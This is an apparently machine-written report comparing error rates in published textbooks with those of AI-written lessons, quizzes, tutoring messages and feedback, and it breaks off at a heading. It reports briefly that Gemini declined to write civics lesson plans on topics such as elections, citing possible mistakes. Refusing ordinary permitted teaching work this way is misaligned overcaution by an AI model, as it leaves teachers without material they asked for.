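# Accuracy and Calibration Standards for AI Models That Write Instructional Material

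## Instructional material, its errors and how models write it

Instructional material is text, images, exercises or feedback meant to teach, whether in print, on a screen or in a message from a tutoring system. People wrote nearly all of it until recently, but language models have written some of it since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Current models can work through a problem at length, search the web and run code before they answer, which makes them more accurate than the models of a few years ago. They still produce false statements, which pupils may learn as fact.

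An accuracy standard for a model that writes instructional material would limit how often that material can be wrong, and a calibration standard would set how closely the model's confidence must match how often it is right. Both standards depend on what material the model writes, what qualifies as an error and how to count errors.

### Four forms of model-written material

Lesson and chapter text is the most familiar form of instructional material, and people usually ask for it in one line. Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, asked ten history teachers how they would prompt a chatbot for a lesson plan. Most wrote a broad request naming a topic and a grade, and only two said they would ask for a revision afterwards. If the request includes no source, the model writes the lesson from what it learned in training, plus a web search if it runs one.

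Course designers use longer processes to produce material with AI. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (2026) describes training chapters that AI drafts to a fixed outline (overview, objectives, content, key concepts, assessment). The drafts then go through a condensing pass, a readability pass and a six-part checklist. People spend most of their effort judging whether a draft fits the course plan, but a draft that fits the plan can still contain factual errors, such as a wrong date.

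A model can also rewrite an existing text. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025) describes Learn Your Way, a system that starts from a textbook chapter. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the chapter for a given school grade and swaps in examples from the pupil's interests, such as using basketball to explain Newton's third law. It then makes slides, an audio lesson, a mind map and quizzes from the rewritten text. Having a source helps, but a mistake in the rewritten text can turn up in everything made from it.

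Instructional material also includes worksheets and images. A worksheet is lesson text with tasks in it, and teachers often ask for the same sheet at several reading levels. An image model usually generates the pictures from a written description. The LearnLM Team found that even the best image models of 2025 did poorly at plain explanatory drawings because they had been trained mostly to produce realistic detail. The team trained a model for this purpose, but expert raters still scored the illustrations lower than any other component.

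For a question with an answer key, the model writes the question, the right answer and, for multiple choice, some wrong answers. Teachers disagree about how well this works. In Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), a biology teacher says that writing multiple-choice questions now takes her five minutes instead of an hour. A maths teacher in the same story finds checking for mistakes so tiresome that she would rather write the questions herself. Maths may be harder for the models, or she may check more closely.

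Models also write tutoring messages and feedback. The model receives a question and a learner's answer, sometimes with a reference solution or marking scheme, and writes a verdict and an explanation. The message often reaches the learner without passing through a teacher. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), the faulty feedback on statistics exams ranged from single wrong words to rejections of correct answers and false explanations of statistical concepts.

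### How many teachers use AI

About six in ten American teachers use AI for their work, and the figure has stopped climbing. Surveys by the polling firm Gallup found that 60% used it in the 2024–25 school year (Malek Ash, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*) and that 59% of educators in primary and secondary schools did in 2025–26 (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). The later survey reached 1,952 people in July and August 2026 (Utecht, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*). The trade newspaper Education Week found that 34% of teachers used AI in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). Use then held steady for a year (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*).

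The share of teachers varies widely among other countries. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* put the average across its members at around one in three, with about 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and under 20% in France and Japan. Those figures are from 2024, so they are probably too low now.

The best breakdown by form of material comes from England, where the survey app Teacher Tapp questioned between 8,000 and 10,000 teachers in November and December 2025. Wespieser, in *From novelty to normal*, reported that among teachers who had used AI for schoolwork, 54% used it for lesson planning, 50% for quizzes, 46% for marking and 45% for test materials. In primary schools, 55% used it to create images. But only 14% of teachers had used AI to plan their most recent lesson, and 1% had used it to plan the whole lesson. The 14% figure deserves more weight than the 54%, because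 "has used AI for lesson planning" includes everyone who tried it once.

### Why a lesson is a riskier place for an error than a chat

People most often catch a false statement because it sounds wrong to them, but novices don't know enough to catch errors this way. A pupil reading about mitosis for the first time has nothing to compare the text with, whereas someone who asks a chatbot which dishwasher to buy knows roughly what dishwashers do and can shop around.

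School gives instructional material more authority. Teachers tell pupils to learn it, tests reward agreement with it, and a pupil who doubted every line would learn little. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026), an interview study of schools in Punjab, Pakistan, describes a teacher who generated a twelve-question paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. At another institution, a vice-principal restricted staff use of ChatGPT because an answer written with its help had conflicted with the set book. Material that departs from a textbook is not necessarily false, since the textbook may be wrong. For an accuracy standard, a factual error is a claim that is false on the best available evidence and that the text does not declare to be a simplification.

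An error also does more harm when more people read it. A wrong chat answer misleads one person, while a worksheet goes to thirty pupils and a published chapter to many thousands. A tutoring message has one reader, but the model may repeat its mistake to every pupil who asks the same question. Mistakes in these private messages are also harder to catch and correct than those on a shared page, which has one master copy to fix and many readers who might notice the error.

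### Six kinds of error

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A history sheet dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1991. | It fell in 1989. |
| Faulty reasoning | "Every square is a rectangle. This shape is not a square, so it is not a rectangle." | The first sentence is true and the conclusion does not follow. |
| Wrong answer key | A quiz asks for 15% of 80, and the key gives 15. | The answer is 12. |
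| Mislabelled image | In a drawing of a flower, the label "stamen" points to the pistil. | The label names the wrong part. |
| Outdated statement | A 2026 geography lesson gives the kuna as Croatia's currency. | Croatia adopted the euro in 2023. |
| Misleading omission | A civics text explains that the Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race, then moves on. | Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting for decades afterwards. |

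*K12Vista* (2025), a set of school questions for testing models, sorts errors differently, into eight kinds that include misread questions, miscalculations and incomplete answers. That scheme suits someone repairing a model because it classifies errors by where the model's working went wrong. The six kinds above are based on what the learner sees on the page.

Omissions are harder to catch. Every sentence in the civics example is true, so checking them one at a time will reveal no error. The checker also has to write down what an ordinary reader would conclude (that Black citizens could vote freely from 1870) and judge whether that is true.

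### Claims, and why error rates do not compare

The natural unit for counting is the claim, a single statement that a checker can judge true or false by itself. Here is a paragraph from an imaginary biology lesson:

> The heart has four chambers. The right ventricle pumps blood to the lungs, where it picks up oxygen. The left ventricle, which has the thinner wall, pumps it to the rest of the body.

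It contains five claims:

1. The human heart has four chambers.
2. The right ventricle pumps blood to the lungs.
3. Blood picks up oxygen in the lungs.
4. The left ventricle has a thinner wall than the right.
5. The left ventricle pumps blood to the rest of the body.

Claim 4 is false. The left wall is much thicker because it has to pump blood around the whole body. One of the five claims is false, so the error rate is 20%.

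The word "human" in claim 1 is an addition. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) propose that missing context like this matters only if supplying it would change the verdict. Adding "human" would change the verdict, because a frog's heart has three chambers.

The count doesn't have to be five, though. Counted by sentence, the same paragraph has one error in three. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of two sentences about where France is and how many people lived there in 2026, excluding the overseas departments. One published method splits them into four claims and another into two. If the year were wrong, the error rate would be 25% under the first method and 50% under the second. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California can be divided until one of the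 claims is "California exists", and counting claims like that makes a text look more accurate than it is.

Counting errors per page or per message makes comparison harder still, because the same model's error rate then depends on how many claims each page or message contains. Suppose that 1% of a model's claims are false and that errors occur independently. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) examined 15 model answers by hand, which contained 410 claims in total, or about 27 each. The chance that a 27-claim answer contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%. The chance is about 5% for a tutoring message with five claims and about 45% for a dense textbook page with sixty.

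Real errors are not independent, either. A model that misreads a pupil's answer will tend to get the whole explanation wrong, so many false claims appear in few messages. Converting one error rate into another requires knowing how many claims each unit contains and how the errors cluster.

### Hallucination and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible but false or invented statement that a language model produces, such as a made-up quotation. Researchers often use the word more broadly. Some of the surveys that *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) summarises also apply it to output that departs from the user's request or from earlier text. A lesson written for the wrong grade could be a hallucination under this broader definition, but not under the narrower one.

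Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model attaches 90% confidence to each of 200 claims and 180 turn out true, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 140 are true, it is overconfident. Calibration can be good even when accuracy is poor. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but too inaccurate to write a textbook. Calibration is useful because it shows which claims to check or leave out. Ordinary lesson prose loses this information because it states solid and shaky claims in the same tone.

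### Accuracy is not teaching quality

The civics study by Trust and colleagues measured the kind of thinking that AI-written lesson plans required and the diversity of their content, not their accuracy. In August 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for lesson plans on the 53 standards of the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum, once with a plain request and once asking for a "highly interactive" lesson. This produced 310 plans containing 2,230 activities. About 45% of the activities required pupils only to remember something, and 10% required the higher-level skills of analysing, evaluating or creating. The researchers found no diverse or multicultural content in 94% of activities. Robert Maloy, one of the researchers, told Klein (2025), in *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans*, that pupils would be "just getting a conventional textbook represented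 in a different way".

That is a serious criticism of those plans, which were made with models now two years old. But it doesn't show how many of the plans' statements were false, because the researchers did not count them. How engaging a lesson is doesn't determine whether its facts are right. One detail relevant to accuracy is that Gemini declined to write plans on some topics, including elections, on the grounds that it could make mistakes. Declining leaves a gap in the course, but a teacher can see it.

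In the LearnLM Team's trial, 30 teenagers who studied a chapter with Learn Your Way scored higher than 30 who read it in an ordinary digital reader, both immediately and three days later. So model-written material can teach well, at least over one chapter. The team's expert raters rightly scored accuracy separately from qualities such as engagement, but their scale gave half marks to content with "minor inaccuracies". A school therefore cannot work out from an average score how many false statements its pupils will read. The raters also judged faithfulness to the source chapter, but a faithful rewrite repeats any mistakes in the source.

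### The path of an error

If a model writes that the left ventricle has the thinner wall, the teacher who asked for the lesson may read it through and miss the mistake, particularly if biology is not her subject. A physics teacher warned Farooq and colleagues that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a colleague without grounding in the subject would pass it on. Another of their interviewees, who had classes of 50 to 70 pupils and frequent duties outside teaching, expected colleagues facing a backlog to stop asking whether AI was doing harm. These are the accounts of a few teachers in one province, but teachers elsewhere also commonly get little support for checking. Malek Ash and Senseman reported in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that in early 2026 only 18% of American public-school teachers had received any formal guidance on using AI.

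The residual error rate measures the errors that get past every check and reach learners. When a lesson contains a false sentence, some pupils will skip it, and one or two may know it is wrong. The rest will believe it and revise from it, and if the same model wrote the quiz, their wrong answer may match the key. Unless somebody notices the error, the same lesson will be used again next year. If somebody does notice, the teacher can correct the file and tell the class, but the pupils will still have the printed sheets and will have to unlearn what they read.

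## How many errors published textbooks contain

Schools have always used textbooks that contain errors, so an accuracy standard for AI models needs a human baseline, which is the error rate of the books pupils already use. Most available counts come from scandals, in which someone searched for errors in books they already distrusted, and most mix false statements with misprints. A few studies counted more carefully, but they covered single topics or encyclopedias.

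### Books already in classrooms

*Review of Middle School Physical Science Texts* (Hubisz), now 25 years old, is one of the most thorough inspections of school science books. A group of physicists and physics teachers read the physical science in American textbooks for pupils of about 11 to 14, with at least two reviewers for each major book. They included some old editions because schools were still using them. The review covered 12 of the most popular books, which reached an estimated 80% of American middle-school pupils, according to *Middle School Science Texts Full of Errors, Review Finds* (Galley, 2001).

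The reviewers listed nearly everything they objected to. One book gave a wrong formula for the volume of a sphere. Another put the Moon's mass at a sixth of the Earth's, when it is about an eightieth. A photograph of the singer Linda Ronstadt was labeled as a silicon crystal. But the list also included objections that were not factual errors, such as a picture of a pupil without safety glasses and a science-fiction story with no usable science in it. The reviewers gave no total. Hubisz wrote that a full list would have taken more than 500 pages, which conveys exasperation but does not give an error rate.

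Partial counts are possible for two of the books. In Glencoe's *Science Interactions*, which Hubisz considered the best of the widely used books, the reviewers found almost 20 errors in the figures of one 100-page stretch. Their page-by-page list of major errors and omissions in Addison-Wesley's *Science Insights* has 45 entries up to page 573.

Some of the entries are doubtful. The reviewers faulted the Glencoe book for giving Newton's birth year as 1642 instead of 1643. Newton was born on Christmas Day 1642 by the calendar then in use in England and in January 1643 by the modern one, so both years are defensible. Other entries cover several errors, since the reviewers often gave one line to a mistake that appeared on two or three pages.

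The way publishers produced these books may explain some of the errors. None of the listed authors Hubisz's team contacted would claim to have written the book. A publishers' representative told Galley that different writers may prepare chapters at the same time, which could explain why the Addison-Wesley book defines heat correctly in one chapter and incorrectly in another.

Schwartz (2003), in *More Than Texts Need Reform in Middle Schools*, agreed that a reader could open a book at random and find several mistakes, but asked whether Hubisz had looked for improvement since California took steps to get better textbooks in 2000. The question is fair, but it can't be answered from Hubisz's review.

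In 2010, Virginia asked five scholars to do a similar review of history textbooks, including *Our Virginia: Past and Present*. The Washington Post had reported that this book, then in classrooms, described thousands of Black soldiers fighting for the Confederacy, a claim that most historians reject. *Historians Expose Error-Filled Virginia Textbooks*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, reports that the scholars found errors such as a Confederacy of 12 states instead of 11 and an American entry into the First World War in 1916 instead of 1917. One historian's list of errors in a second book, *Our America: To 1865*, was ten pages long.

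The Virginia review allows a rough comparison between publishers, though its ten pages of errors don't give an error rate. Four of the scholars read only books from Five Ponds Press, a small firm whose one author had no training as a historian. The fifth read the Civil War material in nine books from other publishers and singled out one for particular problems. The state had approved books from all of these publishers, so a school could learn little from approval alone about how many errors a book contained.

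Individual teachers also find errors in books. In *Error carried forward*, Marshall (2022) describes finding about 15 wrong answers in a new British physics textbook, and later a primary-school curriculum that said Mars has no atmosphere and taught seven-year-olds that the Earth's mantle is liquid rock. Marshall also objected to the statement that light "bounces", which many primary teachers would defend as a simplification. An error count therefore depends partly on how strictly the counter treats simplifications.

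### Books offered to Texas

Texas is one of the largest buyers of textbooks in the United States, and its reviewers inspect books before pupils receive them. Its very large error totals therefore come mostly from proposed books, which publishers could still correct.

The best-documented case began in November 1991, when Mel and Norma Gabler, known as conservative critics of textbooks, gave the Texas state board of education a list of more than 230 factual errors in new American history books from five publishers. A professor of history and economics whom they had hired compiled the list, and more than half of the errors were wrong dates (Viadero, 1991, *Texas Board Delays Decision on Error-Filled History Texts*). The state's advisory committee had already read the books, ordered some corrections and recommended adoption. According to one teacher's edition, the United States settled the Korean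 War with the atomic bomb. The publisher explained that the words "could have" had dropped out of the sentence.

The board told the publishers to check again. The publishers and the state education agency found more than 3,700 mistakes, about 16 times as many as the Gablers had, though not all were factual errors. The Gablers then found more than 160 errors that the second check had missed, including a statement that the Emancipation Proclamation took effect in 1963 (Viadero, 1992, *Texas Board Fines Publishers Over Error-Filled Textbooks*). If publishers under that much public pressure could miss that many errors, any single count is probably too low.

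A better guide to what pupils received comes from July 1992, when the board fined ten publishers $860,000 for errors in 27 new editions that the publishers had certified as error-free. These included some of the history books, along with texts in mathematics, physics and English. Viadero (1992), in *Texas Assesses $860,000 in New Fines For Textbook Errors*, gives the rates as $3,000 for a factual error and $1,000 for a technical one, so the fines imply a count:

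- If every error was factual, there were 860,000 ÷ 3,000 = 287 of them, or about 11 per book.
- If none was factual, there were 860,000 ÷ 1,000 = 860, or about 32 per book.

Board members said that many of the errors were not factual, so there were fewer than 11 factual errors per book. Publishers also complained that the board had counted some errors twice, once in the student edition and once in the teacher edition.

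Ten years later the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, reviewed social studies books that publishers had proposed to the state. Its *Textbook victory for Texas children* reports that 16 reviewers identified 533 factual errors in 26 books, or about 20 per book. Patterson (2002) told the board in *State Board of Education Public Hearing* that a schoolteacher and a university scholar read each book. Publishers acted on close to 70% of the 533. If the rest were not errors, the average falls to about 14 per book.

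The foundation had a political interest in these books, and Texas uses the term "factual error" broadly. The Texas House Research Organization, a research office of the state legislature, noted that after a 1995 law restricted the board's powers over content, disputes shifted toward identifying factual errors. Anyone who wants a passage changed therefore has a reason to call it a factual error. The term also covers misprints. The first entry in the Texas Education Agency's 2025 *Factual Errors Report* is a worksheet that prints "can represent" twice in a row. Pupils would copy the mistake, as noted in the entry, but it would not teach them anything false.

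By far the largest total is from 2007, when reviewers reported 109,263 errors in mathematics books proposed to Texas. Plait pointed out in *Texas textbooks technically taxed* that the publishers still had time to correct the books before pupils saw them. The St. Louis Skeptical Society's blog post *More about Texas* (2007) attributes more than 86,000 of the errors to one publisher, Houghton Mifflin, and puts the total at five times the previous year's. Without Houghton Mifflin, the total would have been about 23,000, close to the previous year's.

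The figure of 109,263 is unsuitable as an error rate because it counts errors in drafts, and most of those errors came from one firm. One wrong answer could also appear in several places, because a mathematics programme consists of many separate items. The state's list of the programmes it bought that year, *Instructional Materials Adopted* (2008), has separate entries for student editions, teacher editions and Spanish versions.

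### The Bluebonnet corrections

The Texas Education Agency developed Bluebonnet Learning, a set of reading and mathematics lessons that the state board approved in November 2024. In January 2026, when the lessons were already in classrooms, the agency asked the board to approve about 4,200 edits across more than 2,100 components, such as workbooks and teacher guides. The Texas Tribune reported that about a quarter of the state's school districts, with some 400,000 pupils, had said they were using at least part of the reading curriculum.

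The edits included 547 requests to replace images because of licensing problems, about 13% of the total, along with typos, formatting errors and wrong page numbers. Teachers had also complained about incorrect answer keys and missing pages, and one administrator could not find a story that the teacher guide listed.

Colin Dempsey, the agency official in charge of the review process, said that factual errors were "minimal" but gave no figure. The agency's spokesman, Jake Kobersky, told The Texas Tribune that 4,200 was the number of changes, some of which were simply improvements teachers had suggested. In Associated Press' *Hundreds of corrections being issued for Texas' Bible-infused curriculum* (2026), Kobersky put the number of changes at about 1,900, including duplicates where the same correction applied to a teacher guide, a workbook and other documents.

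The agency was defending its own product, but its account is plausible, since a single mistake in a lesson can easily need three or four edits. But typos are not always harmless, as board member Tiffany Clark argued about mathematics equations. If a typo in an answer key changes 12 to 21, the answer is wrong. Without a breakdown of the edits, the number of factual errors in Bluebonnet could be a few dozen or several hundred.

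Bluebonnet's 4,200 edits covered far more material than the 16 that four other publishers requested at about the same time, though news reports often compare the two numbers. The Texas State Board of Education's *Report of the State Board of Education Committee on Instruction* (2026) shows that the other four had submitted edits to a handful of titles, such as an algebra course and some phonics readers. Bluebonnet's edits covered reading and mathematics for all of primary school in English and Spanish, plus mathematics up to Algebra II. The 16 also counts only the edits that publishers requested, and a publisher that doesn't look for errors will request very few.

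Even so, board members who had seen many such requests called this one unprecedented. The board had already approved an earlier set of updates to the reading lessons in April 2025 (Texas State Board of Education, 2026). Printing, shipping and disposal will cost up to $8.4 million, The Texas Tribune reported, or about $2,000 per edit. The agency dismissed the vendor it held responsible. In August a Colorado school district dropped its plan to use the reading lessons, partly because of the errors (Ayala, 2026, *Colorado district mirroring Houston ISD reforms backtracks on Bluebonnet*).

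### Studies with a denominator

Two psychology studies examined introductory textbooks in use at universities and recorded both how much the reviewers checked and what they found wrong.

In *Failing Grade*, Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues (2019) examined how 30 textbooks explain statistical significance and found that 89% of those that defined or explained the term got it wrong. A result is usually called significant if results at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. The most common mistake is to treat the 5% as the probability that the result occurred by chance.

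In *Failing grade, or a C+?*, a tentative defence of the most common wrong definition of statistical significance, Pegler (2019) notes that Cassidy and colleagues judged only one definition per book, the one most central to the reader's experience. The 89% error rate therefore applies to a single claim, which the researchers chose because people so often get it wrong, and not to a whole book. Cassidy and colleagues also note that psychology professors themselves misunderstand significance testing. When experts share a mistake, nearly every textbook may contain it, and a student who checks one book against another would find that they agree.

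The other study, by Warne, Astle and Hill, covered a whole topic. It compared what 29 textbooks said about human intelligence with research summaries that experts widely supported, according to Utah Valley University's *New UVU Research Examines Inaccuracies in Psychology Textbooks*. The study found 43 inaccurate statements and another 129 of questionable accuracy (Jarrett, 2018), and about three-quarters of the books had at least one inaccuracy. The average is 1.5 errors per book if only the inaccurate statements count, and 5.9, about four times as many, if the questionable ones count too.

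Two of the researchers, Warne, Astle and Hill, coded five of the books independently to check that they agreed. *Supplemental File for What Do Undergraduates Learn About Human Intelligence?* lists every statement they objected to, so readers can dispute the judgements one by one. Some psychologists surely would, because intelligence research is a contentious field.

The best-known comparison of reference works had the same difficulty. In 2005, journalists at *Nature* sent academic experts pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopædia Britannica. The exercise itself was not peer reviewed, as *Nature's Flawed Study of Wikipedia's Quality* (Rough Type) points out. Across 42 pairs, the experts' reports yielded 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article (The Signpost, *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica*, 2005). Only eight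 were serious, four in each encyclopedia (Times Higher Education, *Wikipedia matches Encyclopaedia Britannica for science, peer review finds*, 2005).

Britannica demanded a retraction. Its *Fatally Flawed* (2006) argues that dozens of the 123 errors *Nature* counted were not errors. *Nature* had included omissions and misleading statements along with false ones, and its journalists had not verified what the experts told them. One expert corrected the spelling of the Italian town Crotone, which Britannica had right. Another complained of omissions in a 6,000-word article on lipids after seeing only its 350-word introduction. *Nature* had assembled one "article" from passages in two entries.

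Those serious faults make 2.9 errors per article too high a count of false claims. But Britannica accepted some of the experts' criticisms and corrected those points. Its editors had their own reasons to reject the rest. The disputed items include judgement calls, such as whether an article on the Haber-Bosch process should show the chemical equation.

### From counts to rates

To convert these counts into errors per claim, we need to suppose that an illustrated school page makes 30 claims and a university page 60, that a school textbook has 800 pages, and that a psychology textbook spends 15 pages on intelligence. For the encyclopedia, suppose an article has 800 words and makes one claim every ten words, or 80 claims in total. Britannica's article on the physicist Paul Dirac had 825 words, so 800 is at least realistic for a short entry.

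| Count | Arithmetic | Errors per page | Errors per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors and omissions in one science book (Hubisz) | 45 ÷ 573 pages | 0.08 | 0.26% |
| Errors in figures, another science book (Hubisz) | 20 ÷ 100 pages | 0.20 | 0.67% |
| Errors of all kinds in certified books, 1992 (Viadero) | 11 to 32 per book ÷ 800 pages | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.04% to 0.13% |
| Factual errors in proposed social studies books, 2002 (Texas Public Policy Foundation) | 20.5 per book ÷ 800 pages | 0.03 | 0.09% |
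| Inaccurate statements on intelligence (Jarrett) | 1.5 per book ÷ 15 pages | 0.10 | 0.16% |
| The same, with questionable statements (Jarrett) | 5.9 per book ÷ 15 pages | 0.40 | 0.66% |
| All errors in Britannica articles (The Signpost) | 123 ÷ (42 × 80 claims) | n/a | 3.7% |
| Serious errors in Britannica articles (Times Higher Education) | 4 ÷ (42 × 80 claims) | n/a | 0.12% |

The highest figure, 3.7%, is the least useful for textbooks because it comes from an encyclopedia and includes omissions and points that Britannica disputed. The other figures fall between 0.04% and 0.7%. A defensible range for published textbooks is therefore about 0.05% to 0.7% of claims, or one false claim in 2,000 to one in 150. For illustrated school pages with 30 claims each, that is one error every 5 to 67 pages.

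The range is a weak estimate because its top is 14 times its bottom and the page and claim counts behind it are guesses. If a school page makes 60 claims instead of 30, the rates for school books halve. Data could replace some of these guesses. For example, *Introductory Psychology Textbooks' Coverage of Intelligence Research* (Warne, 2017) recorded how many pages each book spent on intelligence.

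The choice of books is a bigger problem. Reviewers often chose books or topics they already suspected, and they counted some quibbles as errors, which pushes the rates up. They also missed errors, as the Gablers' second list showed, and Hubisz's page-by-page list covered only major ones, which pushes the rates down. There is no way to tell from these counts which effect is larger. Most of the school books are more than twenty years old, and the one large recent case, Bluebonnet, has no published count of factual errors.

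A random sample of claims from textbooks in use would resolve most of this uncertainty, but it would have to be large. If the true error rate were 0.3%, a checker would expect to find three errors in 1,000 claims, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.06% to 0.9%. With 30 errors in 10,000 claims, the plausible range would narrow to 0.2% to 0.43%.

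## How often models err when they write teaching material

Measured error rates for model-written teaching material range from about one in 700 tutoring messages to one in 14 feedback messages. Much of the gap comes from differences in the models, the subjects and how strictly errors were counted. Most of the rates are also per message, while the textbook estimate of 0.05% to 0.7% is per claim.

### Tutoring messages in school mathematics

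*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports the lowest error rate, from a trial in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The trial used LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching, on Eedi, a website where pupils answer multiple-choice mathematics questions. When a pupil aged 13 to 15 got a question wrong, LearnLM drafted short chat messages to help. One of 17 qualified teachers approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it.

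LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts. The tutors sent 2,691 of them unchanged and altered the other 926. After the trial, another model sorted the alterations by purpose, and researchers and expert tutors checked the sorting. They also flagged five factual errors, or 0.14% of all drafts, and found no harmful content.

The five errors are minor. In three, LearnLM lost track of the conversation, for example by telling a pupil who had chosen "impossible" that the choice was "certain". The fourth draft gave 2 instead of 3 in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9. The fifth contained a stray word in Chinese characters, which is hardly a factual error.

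This is a good result, but the true number of errors is probably higher. The reviewers looked for errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had altered. If a tutor approved a false statement, it reached the pupil and was not counted. Tutors were also often busy, and 82% of them said LearnLM was most useful for letting them support several pupils at once. If the approved drafts contained errors at the same rate as the altered ones, there would be about 15 more errors, and the overall rate would be about 0.5%. This estimate is probably too high, because a tutor who spotted an error would have altered the draft.

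The count also depends on what the reviewers called an error. About a third of the alterations, affecting about 310 drafts, improved "factual or contextual clarity". In one of these drafts, LearnLM had asked what subtracting 0 from 20 would tell the pupil about a graph, and the tutor asked instead how many students were in the class. The draft was unhelpful but not false. A stricter reader might have counted some of the others as errors. Five errors are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if the reviewers missed none, that count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.3%.

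LearnLM's task was also easy in some respects. The platform gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the right answer and a description of the likely misconception. It had instructions to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and not reveal the answer. A message such as "Nearly! −8 − 4 is?" contains almost no claims that could be false. The LearnLM Team and Eedi warn that the trial is limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature. It is also limited evidence about longer explanations in mathematics.

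### Feedback on statistics exams

The error rate was about 50 times higher in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, although GPT-4 also had the correct solutions. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich, most of them in their first term, took a mock statistics exam with 38 tasks. GPT-4 wrote 2,389 feedback messages. The person who marks the real exam read all of them, and a colleague checked the ones with suspected errors. They found at least one error in 167 messages, or 7%.

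The results differ partly because the Munich researchers counted anything that might mislead or confuse a beginner as an error. GPT-4 was also an older model, and it was explaining statistics instead of asking short questions.

Just over half of the faulty messages came from four of the 38 tasks:

- In 34 messages, GPT-4 took figures from a table in an earlier question when the task had supplied a new one.
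- In 30, it treated a yes-or-no variable (whether a household had children) as the number of children.
- In 14, it showed one formula for chi-squared, a statistic for testing whether two categories are related, and explained a different one.
- In 10, it rejected the correct answer of 0.3021 euros because the sample solution gave 30 cents.

The model made no errors on 13 tasks, so the average of 7% describes hardly any of the tasks well. On the task with the wrong table, almost half the students received false feedback. The same errors also recurred, so a lecturer who tried each task with a few sample answers would probably have found the worst two before the exam.

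The researchers distinguish errors that students should notice from errors that sound convincing. A student who entered 0.30 euros and reads that the answer is 30 cents will be annoyed but can see what happened. The researchers expect convincing errors, such as a fluent but wrong explanation of a concept, to do more lasting harm. Eight messages, for instance, confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as small, medium and large), with nominal variables, whose categories don't. The researchers did not count the two types of error separately, so the 7% can't be split between them.

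Students who answered wrongly, and so most needed a good explanation, also got faulty feedback more often. Of the 167 faulty messages, 137 were replies to wrong answers. The error rate was about 11% for replies to wrong answers and under 3% for replies to right ones. When an answer is wrong, the model has to find the student's mistake and explain the idea again, which leaves more room for error.

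*Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, GPT-4o, on a later mock exam from the same course. The study recorded what kinds of feedback each message contained and found that nearly every message told the student whether the answer was right. It did not count how often that verdict was correct, so it does not show how much the newer model improves on the earlier result.

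### Quizzes, flashcards and short lessons

Error counts for longer material are rougher. *Next-Gen Education* (2025) describes two computing courses at Pennsylvania State University with a total of 650 students. GPT-4o turned lecture recordings and slides into 18 sets of quizzes, flashcards, short lessons and practical scenarios. The instructors found fewer than ten inaccuracies in total.

The count of ten errors is hard to interpret because the instructors' review was "anecdotal", in the paper's word, and the paper doesn't give the number of claims or questions. Ten errors would be a rate of 0.6% if each set contained 100 claims and 1.9% if each contained 30. In an end-of-term survey, more than 40% of respondents in one course and more than half in the other said they had come across incorrect information one to three times. The researchers think these students were mostly reporting the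 same few errors. They may be right, but the survey had no question about what the errors were.

One quiz question in the paper shows how an error can escape a review like this. It concerns pointers, which are variables that hold a memory address, and asks what the instruction "p1 = p2" means. One option is that both pointers now point to the same address, and another is that p2 is copied into p1. Both are true, because copying the address makes both pointers point to the same place. The researchers' prompt had asked for plausible wrong options, but one of the options meant to be wrong was correct.

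A checker who only confirmed that the expected answer was correct would pass this question. To catch the problem, the checker also has to test every wrong option, which means four judgements instead of one for a typical multiple-choice question. Error rates for question banks mean little unless the reviewers checked every option.

### Long factual answers

Benchmarks of long-form factuality are closer to textbook writing because they measure errors per claim. A tester asks a model for a long answer about a topic. Another model usually splits the answer into claims and looks each one up, since this would take a person hours.

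OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results on two such tests: LongFact, which has questions about concepts and objects in many subjects, and FActScore, in which models write biographies. When GPT-5 had web search and time to reason, about 1% of its claims were false, roughly a sixth of the rate for OpenAI's earlier model o3. GPT-5's rate is slightly above the top of the range for published textbooks.

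The comparison is loose. The judging model can be wrong, and at an error rate of 1%, even a few mistaken verdicts matter a lot. People write about the test topics online, so a search usually finds something. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models probably make fewer errors on the same tests. But a teacher who asks for a worksheet may be using a cheaper model that doesn't search.

### An outdated figure from Turkey

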